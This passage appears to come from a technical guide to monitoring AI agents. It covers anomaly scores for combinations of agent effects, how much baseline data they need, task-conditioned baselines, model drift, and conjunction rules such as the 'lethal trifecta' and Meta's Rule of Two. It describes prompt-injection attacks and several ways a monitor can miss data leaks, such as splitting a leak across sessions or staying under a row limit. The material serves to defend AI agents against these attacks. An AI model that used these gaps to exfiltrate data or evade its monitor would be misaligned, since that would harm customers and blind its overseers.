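Das and colleagues argue that a low ratio also guarantees enough past cases of a and b to conclude that they tend not to occur together. This is only true if the monitor handles zeros properly. Suppose none of the ten past sessions with a wiki post included an external email, and then a new session includes both. Only 4.5 joint sessions were expected, so their absence is fairly weak evidence, but a raw count of zero gives a ratio of zero, the most suspicious score possible. If the monitor adds one to every count, the ratio is about 0.2, which is unremarkable.

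The researchers also ignored ratios above a threshold, which they set at 0.02 in most of their experiments. If the monitor adds one to each count, a combination it has never seen can fall below 0.02 only if at least about 50 joint sessions were expected, so the threshold also sets a minimum amount of evidence. The company's pair easily meets this minimum, with 2,034 expected joint sessions.

This prevents many false alarms, but it also makes the monitor miss combinations of rare effects. Suppose the agent creates an administrator account in one session in a thousand and deletes an audit log in one session in a thousand. In 10,000 past sessions, one would expect 0.01 sessions with both by chance, so their absence is not evidence that the combination is unusual. The ratio can't flag the first session that combines them, however alarming it is. A summed surprise would give the two effects about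 20 bits, so an operator who uses the ratio score has good reason to also run a per-dimension baseline.

In most of their 2008 experiments, Das and Schneider allowed up to two attributes in each of the two sets, so one ratio could compare, for example, "database read and no approval" with "external email". They allowed only one attribute per set for KDD Cup 99, a network-connection benchmark with more attributes.

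A record produces many ratios, and one odd value may lower several of them. To combine them, the method divides the attributes into non-overlapping sets and multiplies the ratios. Das and colleagues write that the score is the "maximum product" over all such divisions. They presumably mean the smallest product, since low ratios are suspicious and the largest product would come from the least suspicious division.

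Das and Schneider report better performance with this approach on both real and semi-synthetic data (real records with artificial changes). Their datasets had attributes with many possible values. Joint probability should do worst on such data, because nearly every record contains a rare value. The advantage would probably be smaller for effect records made up only of common yes/no effects. Records that included recipient domains or file names would be more like their data.

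### From odd records to patterns

In the 2008 paper, Das and colleagues also look for groups of odd records with a common source. They give the example of a smuggler who varies his methods to avoid notice but has access to only one port. Each shipment may be odd in a different way, and none odd enough to investigate, but together they make the port suspicious.

The method first scores every record, using either the ratio or a Bayesian network, and labels a fixed share as anomalous. It then examines every subset of records that share particular attribute values (usually no more than two or three), such as the same port, or the same port and shipping line. For each subset, a statistical test compares the share of anomalous records in the new data with the share in the training data. A final correction accounts for the very large number of tests.

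An operator could use the same idea to find a compromised skill. If 1% of the sessions that load a skill normally have low ratios, and 8 of the latest 100 do, the skill is worth investigating even if each session has a plausible explanation. Das and colleagues report that the method accurately detected anomalous patterns in hospital, container shipping and network intrusion data. The method needs several bad records to find anything, so it would not help detect an agent that leaks a customer file once.

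### The objection from representation

Le Lan and Dinh's objection concerns continuous quantities. A continuous variable has a probability density, or probability per unit, which depends on the units used. Suppose half of an agent's sessions read between 1 and 10 rows and the other half read between 1,000 and 10,000. Measured per row, the average density is 1,000 times higher in the first range, because the same share of sessions occupies a much narrower range. If the monitor records the base-10 logarithm of the row count instead, both ranges are one unit wide and have the same average density. The monitor would therefore flag the large reads as unusual only if it used the raw row count, even though the sessions are the same.

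The general rule for one variable is that if a monitor replaces x with f(x), where f is reversible, the density becomes:

new density = old density/|f′(x)|

The density falls where f stretches the scale and rises where f compresses it. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, one can give every point any desired density by choosing an f that stretches and compresses a single dimension. They also prove that, with two or more dimensions, f can swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So knowing the true density and its overall shape is not enough to identify the anomalies.

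Nobody is likely to choose such a transformation, but ordinary data formats can have a similar effect. Le Lan and Dinh built an image of 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them shades of black, with about one in a thousand white. A person would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, but white occupies such a narrow range of colour values that its density is about the same as that of black. A perfect density model would flag only one dark shade of grey, which a viewer would hardly notice.

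T² is partly protected from this problem. Changing the units of a measure, for example from seconds to minutes, does not change T², but taking logarithms does.

The objection is much weaker for yes/no effects, because a category has a probability rather than a density, and renaming the categories doesn't change that probability. The 18 sessions in the company's table are 0.18% of the total under any labels. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this but point out that someone still has to choose the categories, and that this choice may determine whether similar inputs count as identical or distinct.

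*Automatic Construction of Anomaly Detectors from Graphical Models* gives the example of an event at 7:16 when past events happened at 7:15 and 7:17. If the monitor treats time as a quantity whose distribution has a single peak, 7:16 looks more typical than 7:15 or 7:17. If it treats each minute as a separate category, 7:16 looks anomalous because it has never occurred.

The same choice arises when a monitor maps logs to effects. Suppose the company starts recording the recipient's domain for external email instead of a yes or no, and the newsletters are spread evenly over 100 domains. Each newsletter session gains about 6.6 bits of surprise, for a total of 7.8. This exceeds the company's threshold of seven bits, so every newsletter session would raise an alert even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

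Le Lan and Dinh see more promise in methods that divide one density by another, because a reversible transformation changes both by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. The user must choose the second density, which is an explicit guess about what anomalies look like. In Das and Schneider's ratio, the denominator describes sessions in which each effect occurs at its usual frequency, independently of the others. This guess is reasonable if the agent misuses its everyday tools, but poor if it starts using a tool it has never used before.

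Splitting a category can still weaken the ratio, because each smaller category has fewer expected sessions. With 100 recipient domains, the company would expect about 20 past sessions that combined a database read with an email to any given domain, instead of 2,034 for all external email. For most domains, the actual count would be zero. After adding one to each count, the ratio for such a domain is about 0.05. This is above the 0.02 threshold, so the session that the ratio clearly flagged in the original table would no longer raise an alert.

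## How much data a joint baseline needs, and what splitting by task changes

When the company split external email into 100 recipient domains, 10,000 past sessions were no longer enough for its ratio score to flag the suspicious pair. How much data a monitor needs depends on what it has to learn, and it can learn some useful facts about combinations from surprisingly little data.

### Counting what there is to learn

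Suppose a monitor tracks 20 yes/no effects. A per-dimension baseline needs 20 frequencies, one for each effect. A dependency tree needs 39, because the root effect has one frequency and each of the other 19 has two, one for when the effect it depends on is present and one for when it is absent. A full frequency table has 2²⁰ cells, one for each combination of effects. The monitor has to learn 1,048,575 of their probabilities, and the last one follows because they add up to 1.

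| What the monitor estimates | 20 effects | 40 effects |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal frequencies | 20 | 40 |
| Dependency tree with known links | 39 | 79 |
| Frequency of every pair | 190 | 780 |
| Frequency of every triple | 1,140 | 9,880 |
| Full table | 1,048,575 | about 1.1 trillion |

The number of sessions a baseline needs follows fairly directly from these counts. In *Concentration Bounds for Discrete Distribution Estimation in KL Divergence*, Canonne, Sun and Suresh (2023) cite a bound for a monitor that adds one to the count in each of k cells. After n sessions, its expected error is at most (k − 1)/n, where k − 1 is the number of free parameters. The error is the average extra surprise of a new session due to the monitor's probabilities being slightly wrong, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each).

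The full table needs about 15 million sessions to bring the error down to 0.1 bits. Applying the same bound to each frequency separately gives about 560 sessions for a tree with known links and about 290 for the marginal frequencies. The full-table figure is a worst case. An agent that produces only a few hundred combinations might need far fewer sessions with a better method than adding one to every cell.

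Bayesian networks fall between per-dimension and full joint baselines. *Testing Bayesian Networks* (Canonne, Kane and colleagues, 2016) shows that the number of sessions needed to learn one grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions but doubles with each extra parent allowed per dimension.

Choosing the links of a tree also takes data. In *Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu*, Bhattacharyya, Price and colleagues (2020) found that for d dimensions and a tolerated error of ε, Chow and Liu's method needs about d/ε sessions if the true distribution is a tree and about d²/ε² if it is not, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 20 dimensions and an error of 0.1, that is 200 sessions for a tree and 40,000 otherwise.

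Their explanation uses three yes/no variables, any two of which agree about three quarters of the time. A tree can include only two of the three links. To decide which one to leave out, the monitor must distinguish agreement rates that differ by about ε, which takes about 1/ε² sessions. If the data came from a tree, the rates here could be this close only if two of the variables were nearly copies of each other. The sampling errors in those two variables' rates of agreement with the third would then largely cancel when the monitor compared them.

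An agent's effects probably don't form an exact tree, so the higher figure may be the relevant one. But a wrong link is not always a serious mistake. *Sample-Optimal and Efficient Learning of Tree Ising models* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2020) proves that when yes/no data come from a tree, the method produces a distribution close to the true one even if it gets some links wrong.

All these results concern the distribution as a whole, and a good overall fit doesn't guarantee good detection. Suppose the company's baseline puts the probability of a database read with an external email at 5% instead of 0.18%, and scales the other cells down to compensate. The average error is only about 0.06 bits, because the pair hardly ever occurs. But the pair's surprise falls from 9.1 bits to 4.3, so the monitor with a threshold of seven bits misses it.

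### Quantities and the covariance matrix

For p measures, Hotelling's T-squared requires p means and a covariance matrix with p(p + 1)/2 distinct entries, one for each measure and one for each pair. With 20 measures, the matrix has 210 distinct entries.

T² also can't be computed unless there are more past sessions than measures. It divides a session's deviation in each direction by the variance of past sessions in that direction. With two measures and only two past sessions, the sessions are two points on a line, with no variation at right angles to it, so T² would divide by zero. In general, n sessions can vary in at most n − 1 directions. With 15 sessions and 20 measures, at least six directions have zero variance, and the covariance matrix has no inverse. Canonne, Kane and colleagues describe a similar failure in Hotelling's test for comparing two groups as a "serious defect".

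A few sessions above the minimum make the matrix invertible but not reliable. If the measures follow a normal distribution, the average T² of a new, perfectly ordinary session is:

p(n² − 1)/(n(n − p − 2))

With 20 measures and plenty of data, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a new normal session from the baseline averages about 20. With a baseline of 200 sessions the average is 22.5, but with only 30 it is about 75, so a textbook threshold would flag most normal sessions. If one measure is always the sum of two others, as when a log counts internal emails, external emails and all emails, the distance can't be computed however much data there is, and the operator has to drop one of the three.

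### Avoidance is cheaper to show than rarity

A monitor may not need a model of every combination if it only wants to know whether two effects avoid each other. Suppose they have marginal frequencies p₁ and p₂. If they were independent, a session would have both with probability p₁p₂, and the probability that n sessions all lacked the pair would be:

(1 − p₁p₂)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n·p₁p₂)

This falls to 5% when n·p₁p₂ is about 3, because e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. So 3/(p₁p₂) sessions without the pair are enough to conclude, at the usual 5% level, that the effects occur together less often than chance would predict. For the database read and the external email, that takes 3/0.2034, or about 15 sessions. If each effect occurred in 1% of sessions, it would take 30,000.

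Geneticists use the same expected count to study whether mutations in two genes occur together less often than expected by chance. *A novel independence test for somatic alterations in cancer* (Canisius, Martens and Wessels, 2016) gives an example with five tumours and two genes, each altered in two of the tumours. If the alterations were independent, the expected number of tumours with both would be 0.8, and there would be about a 42% chance of finding none. Finding none would therefore be little evidence that the alterations are not independent.

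Showing that a pair is rare is a separate problem. If the pair occurs in a share q of sessions, the probability of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nq), which falls to 5% at n = 3/q. To show that a pair is rarer than 0.2%, the monitor needs 1,500 sessions without it, however common each effect is on its own. After 15 sessions without the pair, the company would have good evidence that the effects occur together less often than they would if they were independent, but the pair could still easily occur in 10% of sessions.

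The 1,500 sessions are enough to show that the pair is rarer than 0.2% only if it never occurs in them. The company's pair has occurred in 0.18% of sessions, so 1,500 sessions would contain 2.7 examples on average. Even the full record, with 18 occurrences in 10,000 sessions, gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.27%, so the company can't yet claim that the pair is rarer than 0.2%. It doesn't need to, because a threshold of seven bits corresponds to a frequency of 0.78%, well above that limit.

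Both calculations assume that sessions are independent. If the agent prepares newsletters all morning, 15 sessions in a row without a database read give almost no evidence of whether the two effects conflict. The monitor should count sessions from several days and from both kinds of work.

### Which combinations are cheap

Two effects that are each common have a large p₁p₂, so the monitor can quickly learn that they avoid each other. They are also the effects whose combination a per-dimension baseline misses, and the connection is exact. If s is the summed surprise of the two effects in bits, then p₁p₂ = 2⁻ˢ, and the number of sessions needed is:

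3/(p₁p₂) = 3 · 2ˢ

If the monitor alerts when the summed surprise exceeds seven bits, it misses only pairs whose sum is seven bits or less. For any of these pairs, 3 · 2⁷ = 384 sessions without the pair are enough to show avoidance. A pair that needs more sessions has a sum above seven bits, so separate baselines already catch it.

This argument is weaker when there are many effects, because ordinary sessions then have a higher summed surprise and the operator must raise the threshold. If one pair can add 12 bits without crossing the threshold, showing that the two effects avoid each other may take about 12,300 sessions. For two effects that each occur in 1% of sessions, a written rule may be better because it needs no training data.

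A monitor that tests 190 pairs at the 5% level will also make nine or ten false discoveries on average if all the effects are independent and common enough to test. It can keep the chance of any false discovery below 5% by dividing the level for each test by 190. The 3 in the formula then becomes ln(190/0.05) ≈ 8.2, which raises the company's requirement from 15 sessions to about 41, so testing 190 pairs instead of one takes less than three times as much data.

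Some studies skip uncommon events. *A multilevel pan-cancer map links gene mutations to cancer hallmarks* tested only pairs of genes with at least 25 mutations each. That minimum would be too low for the company, because two effects that each occur 25 times in 10,000 sessions would occur together by chance in only 0.06 sessions. A better filter is to require at least three expected joint sessions, which two equally common effects reach when each occurs in about 1.7% of the 10,000 sessions.

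The formula also works for larger combinations. If three independent effects each have a frequency of 45.1%, they should all occur together in about 9% of sessions, so 33 sessions without the triple are enough to show that it occurs less often than independence predicts. Four such effects require about 73 sessions, and ten require about 8,600. At a frequency of 10% each, the requirement rises much faster, from 300 sessions for a pair to 3,000 for a triple and 30,000 for four effects.

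But a triple may be absent only because the agent avoids one of its pairs. To learn something new about the triple, the monitor has to compare its frequency with those of its pairs. For instance, suppose the company wants to know whether its agent avoids deleting files in sessions that contain both a database read and an external email. That pair occurs in 0.18% of sessions and deletions occur in 10%, so the company would need 3/(0.0018 × 0.1), or about 16,700 sessions. This requirement hardly matters in practice, because the pair is suspicious with or without a deletion.

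A few sessions can be enough to learn that a triple is avoided, even when its pairs look independent. Suppose three effects each occur in half of all sessions and each pair occurs in a quarter, as independence predicts, but all three never occur together. Then 24 sessions without the triple would be enough to show avoidance. Small groups of common effects therefore need few sessions, but the full table still needs many. A complete record of 20 effects, each near 45%, has a summed surprise of about 20 bits, which requires 3 · 2²⁰, or over three million, sessions.

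A simple model of a whole group can need much less data. *Modeling Mutual Exclusivity of Cancer Mutations* describes groups of genes in which a tumour usually has only one alteration. The error-free version of its model has two parameters, how often the group has any alteration and how often it has extra ones, and the model gave reliable estimates from 200 simulated samples. A similar model might suit an agent that normally uses only one of several outbound channels in a session.

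### How often the next session will be new

Even a well-trained monitor will encounter new combinations, and an operator can estimate how often using a method developed by I. J. Good and Alan Turing. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* explains the method in terms of species: the chance that the next observation is a new species is roughly the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations.

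Suppose a monitor has 500 sessions with 60 different effect records. It has seen 35 of them once, 10 twice, 4 three times and the other 11 at least ten times each. The estimated chance that the next session has a new record is:

35/500 = 7%

We can see why this works by removing each session in turn and checking whether its record appears among the other 499. It is missing for exactly the 35 sessions with a unique record. If the agent runs 100 sessions a day, alerting on every new record would initially produce about seven alerts a day, most of them probably harmless.

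The Good-Turing estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n for n samples, which means a typical error of up to 3.5 percentage points with 500 sessions. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, used a search algorithm to find estimators with about 80% of Good-Turing's mean squared error. These estimators had lower error than Good-Turing in over 96% of runs when there were at least as many samples as categories, but an agent with many possible records may not have that many sessions.

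The operator can also estimate how many new records will appear in the next batch. The Good-Toulmin formula uses t, the size of the new batch divided by the number of past sessions, and the number of records seen once, twice and so on:

new records ≈ t·Φ₁ − t²·Φ₂ + t³·Φ₃ − …

For another 250 sessions, t is 0.5 and the estimate is 17.5 − 2.5 + 0.5 = 15.5 new records. For batches larger than the original sample, t exceeds 1 and its powers grow, so the formula soon becomes unstable.

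The 7% is the total probability of all unseen records. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) distinguishes this total from the probability of each unseen event, which may be far smaller. In the example, any particular unseen record has a 95% upper limit of 3/500, or 0.6%, but the monitor can't distinguish unseen records that are nearly impossible from those that could soon occur.

By contrast, rare records that have already occurred tend to have observed frequencies that are too high. Suppose a leak produces a record with a true frequency of 0.02%. The record would probably not appear in 500 sessions, but if it did, its observed frequency would average 0.21% by Lee and Böhme's formula for this bias, ten times the true value. A single undetected incident in the training data can therefore lower the surprise of the next one from 12.3 bits to about 8.9.

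### Splitting the example by task

So far, the company has treated refund and newsletter sessions as one population. If it knows which kind of task each session was for, it can build a task-conditioned baseline for each kind, learned only from sessions of that kind.

| Effects in the session | Refund sessions | Newsletter sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Database read and external email | 9 | 9 |
| Database read only | 4,491 | 1 |
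| External email only | 1 | 4,491 |
| Neither | 499 | 499 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Only 10 of the 5,000 refund sessions (0.2%) include an external email, so in this task an external email alone carries 9.0 bits of surprise. A per-dimension baseline for refunds flags it immediately, and the alert can simply report that the agent sent an external email while handling a refund.

Splitting by task has turned the anomaly in the relationship between the two effects into a mean shift. Within refund sessions, the effects are independent. The expected number of sessions with both is 0.9 × 0.002 × 5,000 = 9, which matches the observed number. The ratio score is therefore exactly 1, so a monitor that used only this score would no longer detect the anomaly after splitting its data by task.

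Splitting by task can also catch unusual sessions that the original joint baseline misses. A refund session with an external email but no database read looks ordinary in the combined table, where 4,492 sessions have the same two values, but this combination has occurred only once in 5,000 refund sessions. In such a session, the agent might have mistakenly mailed a newsletter instead of processing a refund.

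Splitting by task doesn't remove every relationship between effects. Suppose the 4,500 refunds and 4,500 policy checks from the earlier example all took place in the 5,000 refund sessions. A refund without a policy check then has a summed surprise of only 3.5 bits, even though it occurred in 9 sessions instead of the 450 expected if the two were independent. The company still needs a joint baseline, or a rule, to catch it.

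### Why mixed sessions mislead

Combining unlike sessions can also make unrelated effects look related. For example, an agent might have equal numbers of long and short sessions, with two unrelated effects each occurring in 18% of the long sessions and 2% of the short ones. Each effect then occurs in 10% of all sessions, so the expected rate of both occurring together is 1%. The actual rate is 1.64%, because both effects are more common in long sessions.

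The same mixture can hide a real tendency for the effects not to occur together. If they occurred together half as often within each group as independence predicts, the combined ratio would be 0.82, which looks close to normal.

Canisius and colleagues found this problem in a study of 3,386 tumours. A standard test flagged 21,627 pairs of genes as altered together more often than expected, almost a third of all pairs tested. Their own test, which allows for the total number of alterations in each tumour, flagged none when they limited the expected share of false discoveries to 1%, and one when they raised the limit to 3%. They also tested within each type of cancer, as a monitor might test within each task. But sessions within one task can still differ greatly in length, so a monitor may also need to allow for the total number of actions in each session.

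### What the split costs

Splitting by task leaves fewer sessions for each baseline. If 10,000 sessions cover 50 equally common tasks, each task has only 200. That is still enough to show that two effects occur together less often than chance would predict, provided each occurs in more than about 12% of that task's sessions. But if an effect has never occurred in those 200 sessions, the upper limit on its frequency is 1.5%. Showing that it is rarer than 0.2% would take 1,500 sessions per task, or 75,000 in total. *TraceAegis* has more data for each baseline because its benchmark supplies 1,300 normal traces for each of just two settings, healthcare and corporate procurement.

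Task labels can also be wrong. Suppose the company mistakenly labels 1% of its newsletter sessions as refunds. The refund baseline gains 50 sessions, about 45 of them with an external email, which raises its frequency of external email from 0.2% to 1.1%. A session with the suspicious pair now has a summed surprise of 6.7 bits, just below the threshold. A joint baseline for the same sessions still gives the pair about 9.1 bits, because the mislabelled newsletters rarely include a database read. So it makes sense to keep a joint baseline even when labels are available.

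A task label is safer if it comes from the ticket or job queue that started the session than if the monitor infers it from what the agent did. With an inferred label, a refund session that sends email may end up in the newsletter group, where the email looks normal. For sessions without a label, the company can use the combined joint baseline or a mixture model.

A new task has no history, so it is usually better to start with data from similar tasks than to postpone detection until the monitor has enough sessions. Waiting is risky because the agent may be most likely to make mistakes in unfamiliar work.

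### Borrowing from similar tasks

Partial pooling combines a task's own data with data from related tasks. A simple estimate of the frequency of an effect is:

(N + w·p₀)/(n + w)

Here N of the task's n sessions contain the effect, p₀ is its average frequency in similar tasks, and w is the weight of that average, expressed as a number of sessions. Canonne, Sun and Suresh describe the general version of a familiar correction, which adds a constant to every count and so pulls a yes/no frequency towards 50%. Partial pooling extends this correction by pulling the frequency towards p₀ instead.

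Suppose the company now has ten kinds of customer-service work, and external email has an average frequency of 2% across them. It adds an eleventh task, exchanges, and gives the average the same weight as 48 sessions of data. Before the first exchange session, the estimate is 2%. After 20 exchange sessions, one of them with an external email, the estimate is (1 + 0.96)/68 ≈ 2.9%, while the task's own data would give 5%. After 500 sessions, 25 of them with an external email, the task's own data still gives 5% and the estimate is 4.7%, so the other ten tasks now have little influence.

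The weight should depend on how similar the tasks really are. If the true frequencies across tasks follow a beta distribution, a common model for proportions, then:

w = p₀(1 − p₀)/v − 1

where v is the variance of those frequencies. A standard deviation of two percentage points gives 0.0196/0.0004 − 1 = 48. If the tasks differed more, the weight would be smaller. The monitor must first subtract the variation that comes merely from having few sessions per task, or it will underestimate w.

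The choice of tasks is at least as important. If the company included newsletters and used the overall frequency of 45.1% with the same weight, the estimate after one email in 20 exchanges would be about 33%, and an external email would not look suspicious. The same method works for joint baselines. For example, the company could use the links of one dependency tree for all customer-service tasks and gradually estimate the frequencies for each task separately.

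### Drift

More sessions help only if they come from an agent that behaves like the one now running. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analysed 143,209 runs of coding agents, including runs of several models on the same 110 tasks. With the same general-purpose tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 actions per run and the later GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8. A baseline of action counts from the older model would make many normal runs of the newer one look unusually short.

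These differences were much larger than ordinary variation between runs. At least three of six behavioural measures differed in 96.7% of pairs of different models with the same tools and nearly equal success rates, but in only 0.78% of comparisons between two sets of runs by the same agent.

Changing a setting can have a similar effect. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised the reasoning effort of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 from low to extra high, the average number of actions rose from 31.3 to 54.4. The share of runs in which the agent inspected the workspace after the last counted edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%.

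Some dimensions may hardly change. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) compared four models that each made between 13.07 and 13.81 calls per task to their current environment. But calls to retrieve past records ranged from 0.14 per task for GPT-5.4 to 6.41 for GPT-5.5. When the frequency of one effect changes like this, a per-dimension baseline with 20 effects has to relearn one frequency, a baseline of pairs 19 of its 190, and a baseline of triples 171 of its 1,140.

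Operators don't always know when a model has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a provider can update a model's weights or safety policies without changing the address customers use to reach it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

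Drift limits how long the company can spend collecting the samples described above. At 100 sessions a day, it can collect 15 sessions in a few hours and 1,500 in about two weeks, but 30,000 would take 300 days, and it may well have changed the model by then. With 50 equally common tasks, collecting 1,500 sessions for each would take over two years. Gradually forgetting old data also limits the sample size. If the monitor halves the weight of past sessions every 30 days, as NIDES did, their total weight never exceeds that of about 4,400 new sessions.

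When an agent moves to a new model version, *Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends suspending the agent, discarding its baseline, building a new one and reinstating the agent only after it passes validation. This avoids judging the new model by the old one's behavior, but it also discards information that may still be accurate. A less drastic option is partial pooling, with the old version treated as the similar task. The operator could give the old data a small weight for dimensions that changed in trial runs and a larger weight for the rest.

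*TraceAegis*, by contrast, assumes that new data can add relations between tools but cannot invalidate those it has already found. This keeps its model stable as it learns, but the model would never stop accepting an order of tool calls that was normal only for a retired version of the agent.

Changing an agent's tools can change what the dimensions mean. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three versions of a toolset for simulated household tasks. The first has 13 tools, such as Take, Heat and Slice, and the last merges them into five, each with a parameter that selects the action. A baseline with one dimension per tool name would have to be rebuilt from new data after the merge, and it could no longer distinguish two actions that share a tool. A monitor that reads the parameter and maps each action to the same effect as before can keep its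 history if the agent still uses those actions in roughly the same way.

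## Rules and signatures for dangerous combinations

When an agent's model or tools change, a monitor may have to relearn its baselines. A written rule needs no past sessions. Before its agent first ran, the invented company could have forbidden it to combine a database read with an external email. But someone has to decide in advance which combinations are dangerous, and most rules will also match some legitimate work.

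### Building a conjunction rule

Writing a conjunction rule begins with classifying effects. The class "external email" has to include every tool that can deliver a message to someone outside the company. A calendar invitation can also carry text to an outside address, so a rule that covers only the mail tool would miss it.

Next, the rule's author names the forbidden set, the group of effects that should not occur together. The rule fires whenever all of them are present, whatever else the agent does. A rule about database reads and external email therefore covers a session in which the agent does both and also deletes a file. A separate rule for all three effects would not catch any more sessions, but it could trigger a stronger response.

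The rule must also specify the unit it applies to, such as a session, a day or a group of cooperating agents. If the unit is a session, the agent can save customer records to a file in one session and email the file in the next without triggering the rule. If the unit is a day, the rule will fire almost every day, because the company's 100 daily sessions include about 45 with a database read and about 45 with an external email.

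Exceptions allow combinations that somebody has authorised. If the company requires human approval before the agent emails customer data, its rule can exempt an email that a person has approved. The exemption should cover only that email, because otherwise one approval would exempt every later email in the session.

Finally, the rule's author chooses a response, such as logging the session, alerting a reviewer, or holding the email until someone approves it. To hold the email, the monitor must check the rule when the agent requests to send it, whereas a reviewer can read a log the next day. Blocking legitimate work does more harm than adding an unnecessary log entry, so a rule that blocks should be more precise than one that only logs.

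The company's finished rule might alert a reviewer if one session contains both a database read and an external email that nobody approved.

### Turning the rule into a signature

Suppose nobody approved any of the emails in the 18 past sessions with both effects. The rule then fires 18 times in 10,000 sessions, or about once every five or six days. A reviewer reads all 18 sessions and finds them harmless. The company can reduce these false alarms by turning the rule into an effect-combination signature, which also specifies details such as order, volume, data type or destination.

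| Condition added | Normal sessions released | Still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 18 |
| An external email follows the database read | 4 that sent a newsletter, then looked up addresses that had bounced; 2 that emailed a courier, then opened the customer's record | 12 |
| The agent read more than 50 rows | 7 that looked up one customer and wrote to her about a failed refund | 5 |
| The rows contain contact or payment details | 3 that counted customers by region, then sent a regional newsletter | 2 |
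| The recipient's domain is not on an approved list | 2 that sent an updated mailing list to the company's mailing service | 0 |

Requiring the read to come before the email excludes few real leaks, because an email can't contain data that the agent has not yet read. The monitor must check every email in the session, though, since the agent may send one before the read and another after it. A read followed by an email also doesn't show that the email contained the data. Toxic flow analysis, which looks for risky paths through an agent's tools, and provenance labels, which follow the data itself, address that question.

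The row limit is a bigger weakness. An agent that leaks 50 rows in each of 100 sessions leaks 5,000 customer records without exceeding the limit. Even one record can do serious harm if it contains a customer's payment details and goes to a stranger.

The other two conditions depend on someone keeping good lists. If the company labels database columns by data type, it may overlook a free-text "notes" column where an employee once typed a card number. If the approved mailing service has other clients, an attacker could open an account there and receive the customer list at an approved domain.

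The final signature matches none of the past sessions, but this is weak evidence that it will rarely raise a false alarm. The reviewer chose the conditions by looking at those same sessions and could have kept adding conditions until no session matched. A fairer test would use only the older 5,000 sessions to write the signature, then count matches in the newer 5,000. If there were no matches, the 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate would be 3/5,000, or 0.06%.

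The company can also keep both versions. The monitor could hold an email that matches the signature and only log a session that matches the broader rule. That way, the company still has a record of sessions that don't meet the signature's stricter conditions.

### The lethal trifecta

The best-known conjunction rule for AI agents comes from the programmer Simon Willison. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent three capabilities together:

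- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal the data

The danger comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read. The model receives everything as one sequence of text and can't reliably distinguish its operator's instructions from those in a web page or an email. An attacker could therefore email an agent and ask it to forward the owner's password resets. Willison also describes a single tool for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that combined all three capabilities. It could read comments that anyone could post, open private code, and publish changes containing that code.

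Current methods for detecting hidden instructions are unreliable. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a study in which 14 researchers tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Limiting an agent's capabilities still works when the model follows a malicious instruction, because the agent lacks something the attacker needs.

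If customers can write to the company's agent about refunds, the agent has all three capabilities in the trifecta, so a rule based on capabilities applies to every session. A rule based on effects would require a database read, an external email and a message from outside. If only refund sessions begin with a customer's message, this rule would flag the nine refund sessions with the suspicious pair but not the nine newsletter sessions. However, an agent can also email a customer list to the wrong people by mistake, with no attacker involved, and the rule would miss this in a newsletter session.

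### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to agents that can do damage without stealing data. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

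If a task requires all three and the agent can't start a new session with a fresh context, Meta says the agent should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or another reliable means of validation.

Meta based the rule on the trifecta and on an older rule for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025) notes in *Chromium Docs* that Chromium's developers have been told since 2019 to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

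An operator could apply Meta's version to an email assistant in several ways. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment without real data, which removes B. Or it could write only to trusted recipients, with a person checking any other message, which limits C. Meta also allows an agent to switch from one permitted combination to another during a session. For example, it might browse the web without private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before gaining access to internal systems.

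The Rule of Two would treat the company's sessions very differently from the company's own rule. A refund session has all three properties because it involves a customer's message, the customer database and a change to someone's account. The company would therefore need to supervise every refund, about 4,500 in the past records, even if no attack ever happened. A newsletter session with only trusted inputs has at most two properties, so the agent could read the database and send external email without supervision.

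### Willison's objection and Meta's reply

Willison likes the Rule of Two because it covers more than data theft, but he objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled the combination of A and C "safe". An agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even without private data or access to private systems. He added that an exception for this pair would undermine the rule's simplicity.

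Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied on Hacker News that B covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B can freely write to and communicate with other systems, but only ones that don't matter to its user's security. His examples were an agent in a tight sandbox and one isolated from production systems. Meta also changed the label in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

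Ayzenberg's reply largely answers the objection for harm to the user, but it makes B much harder to apply. If an agent can delete an important file, that file counts as a sensitive system even if its contents are public. The operator therefore has to classify everything the agent can change as well as find the private data, and a mistake could let an agent with all three properties run unsupervised.

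An agent that follows Meta's rule could still harm other people. One of Meta's examples is a research assistant that reads the web and fills out forms at arbitrary addresses but has no access to private data. A malicious page could presumably direct it to submit fraudulent forms on somebody else's site. Meta states that the rule does not protect against every risk from agents, and lists spam, excessive privileges and the agent's mistakes among the risks that need other defences.

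### Why safe parts can be unsafe together

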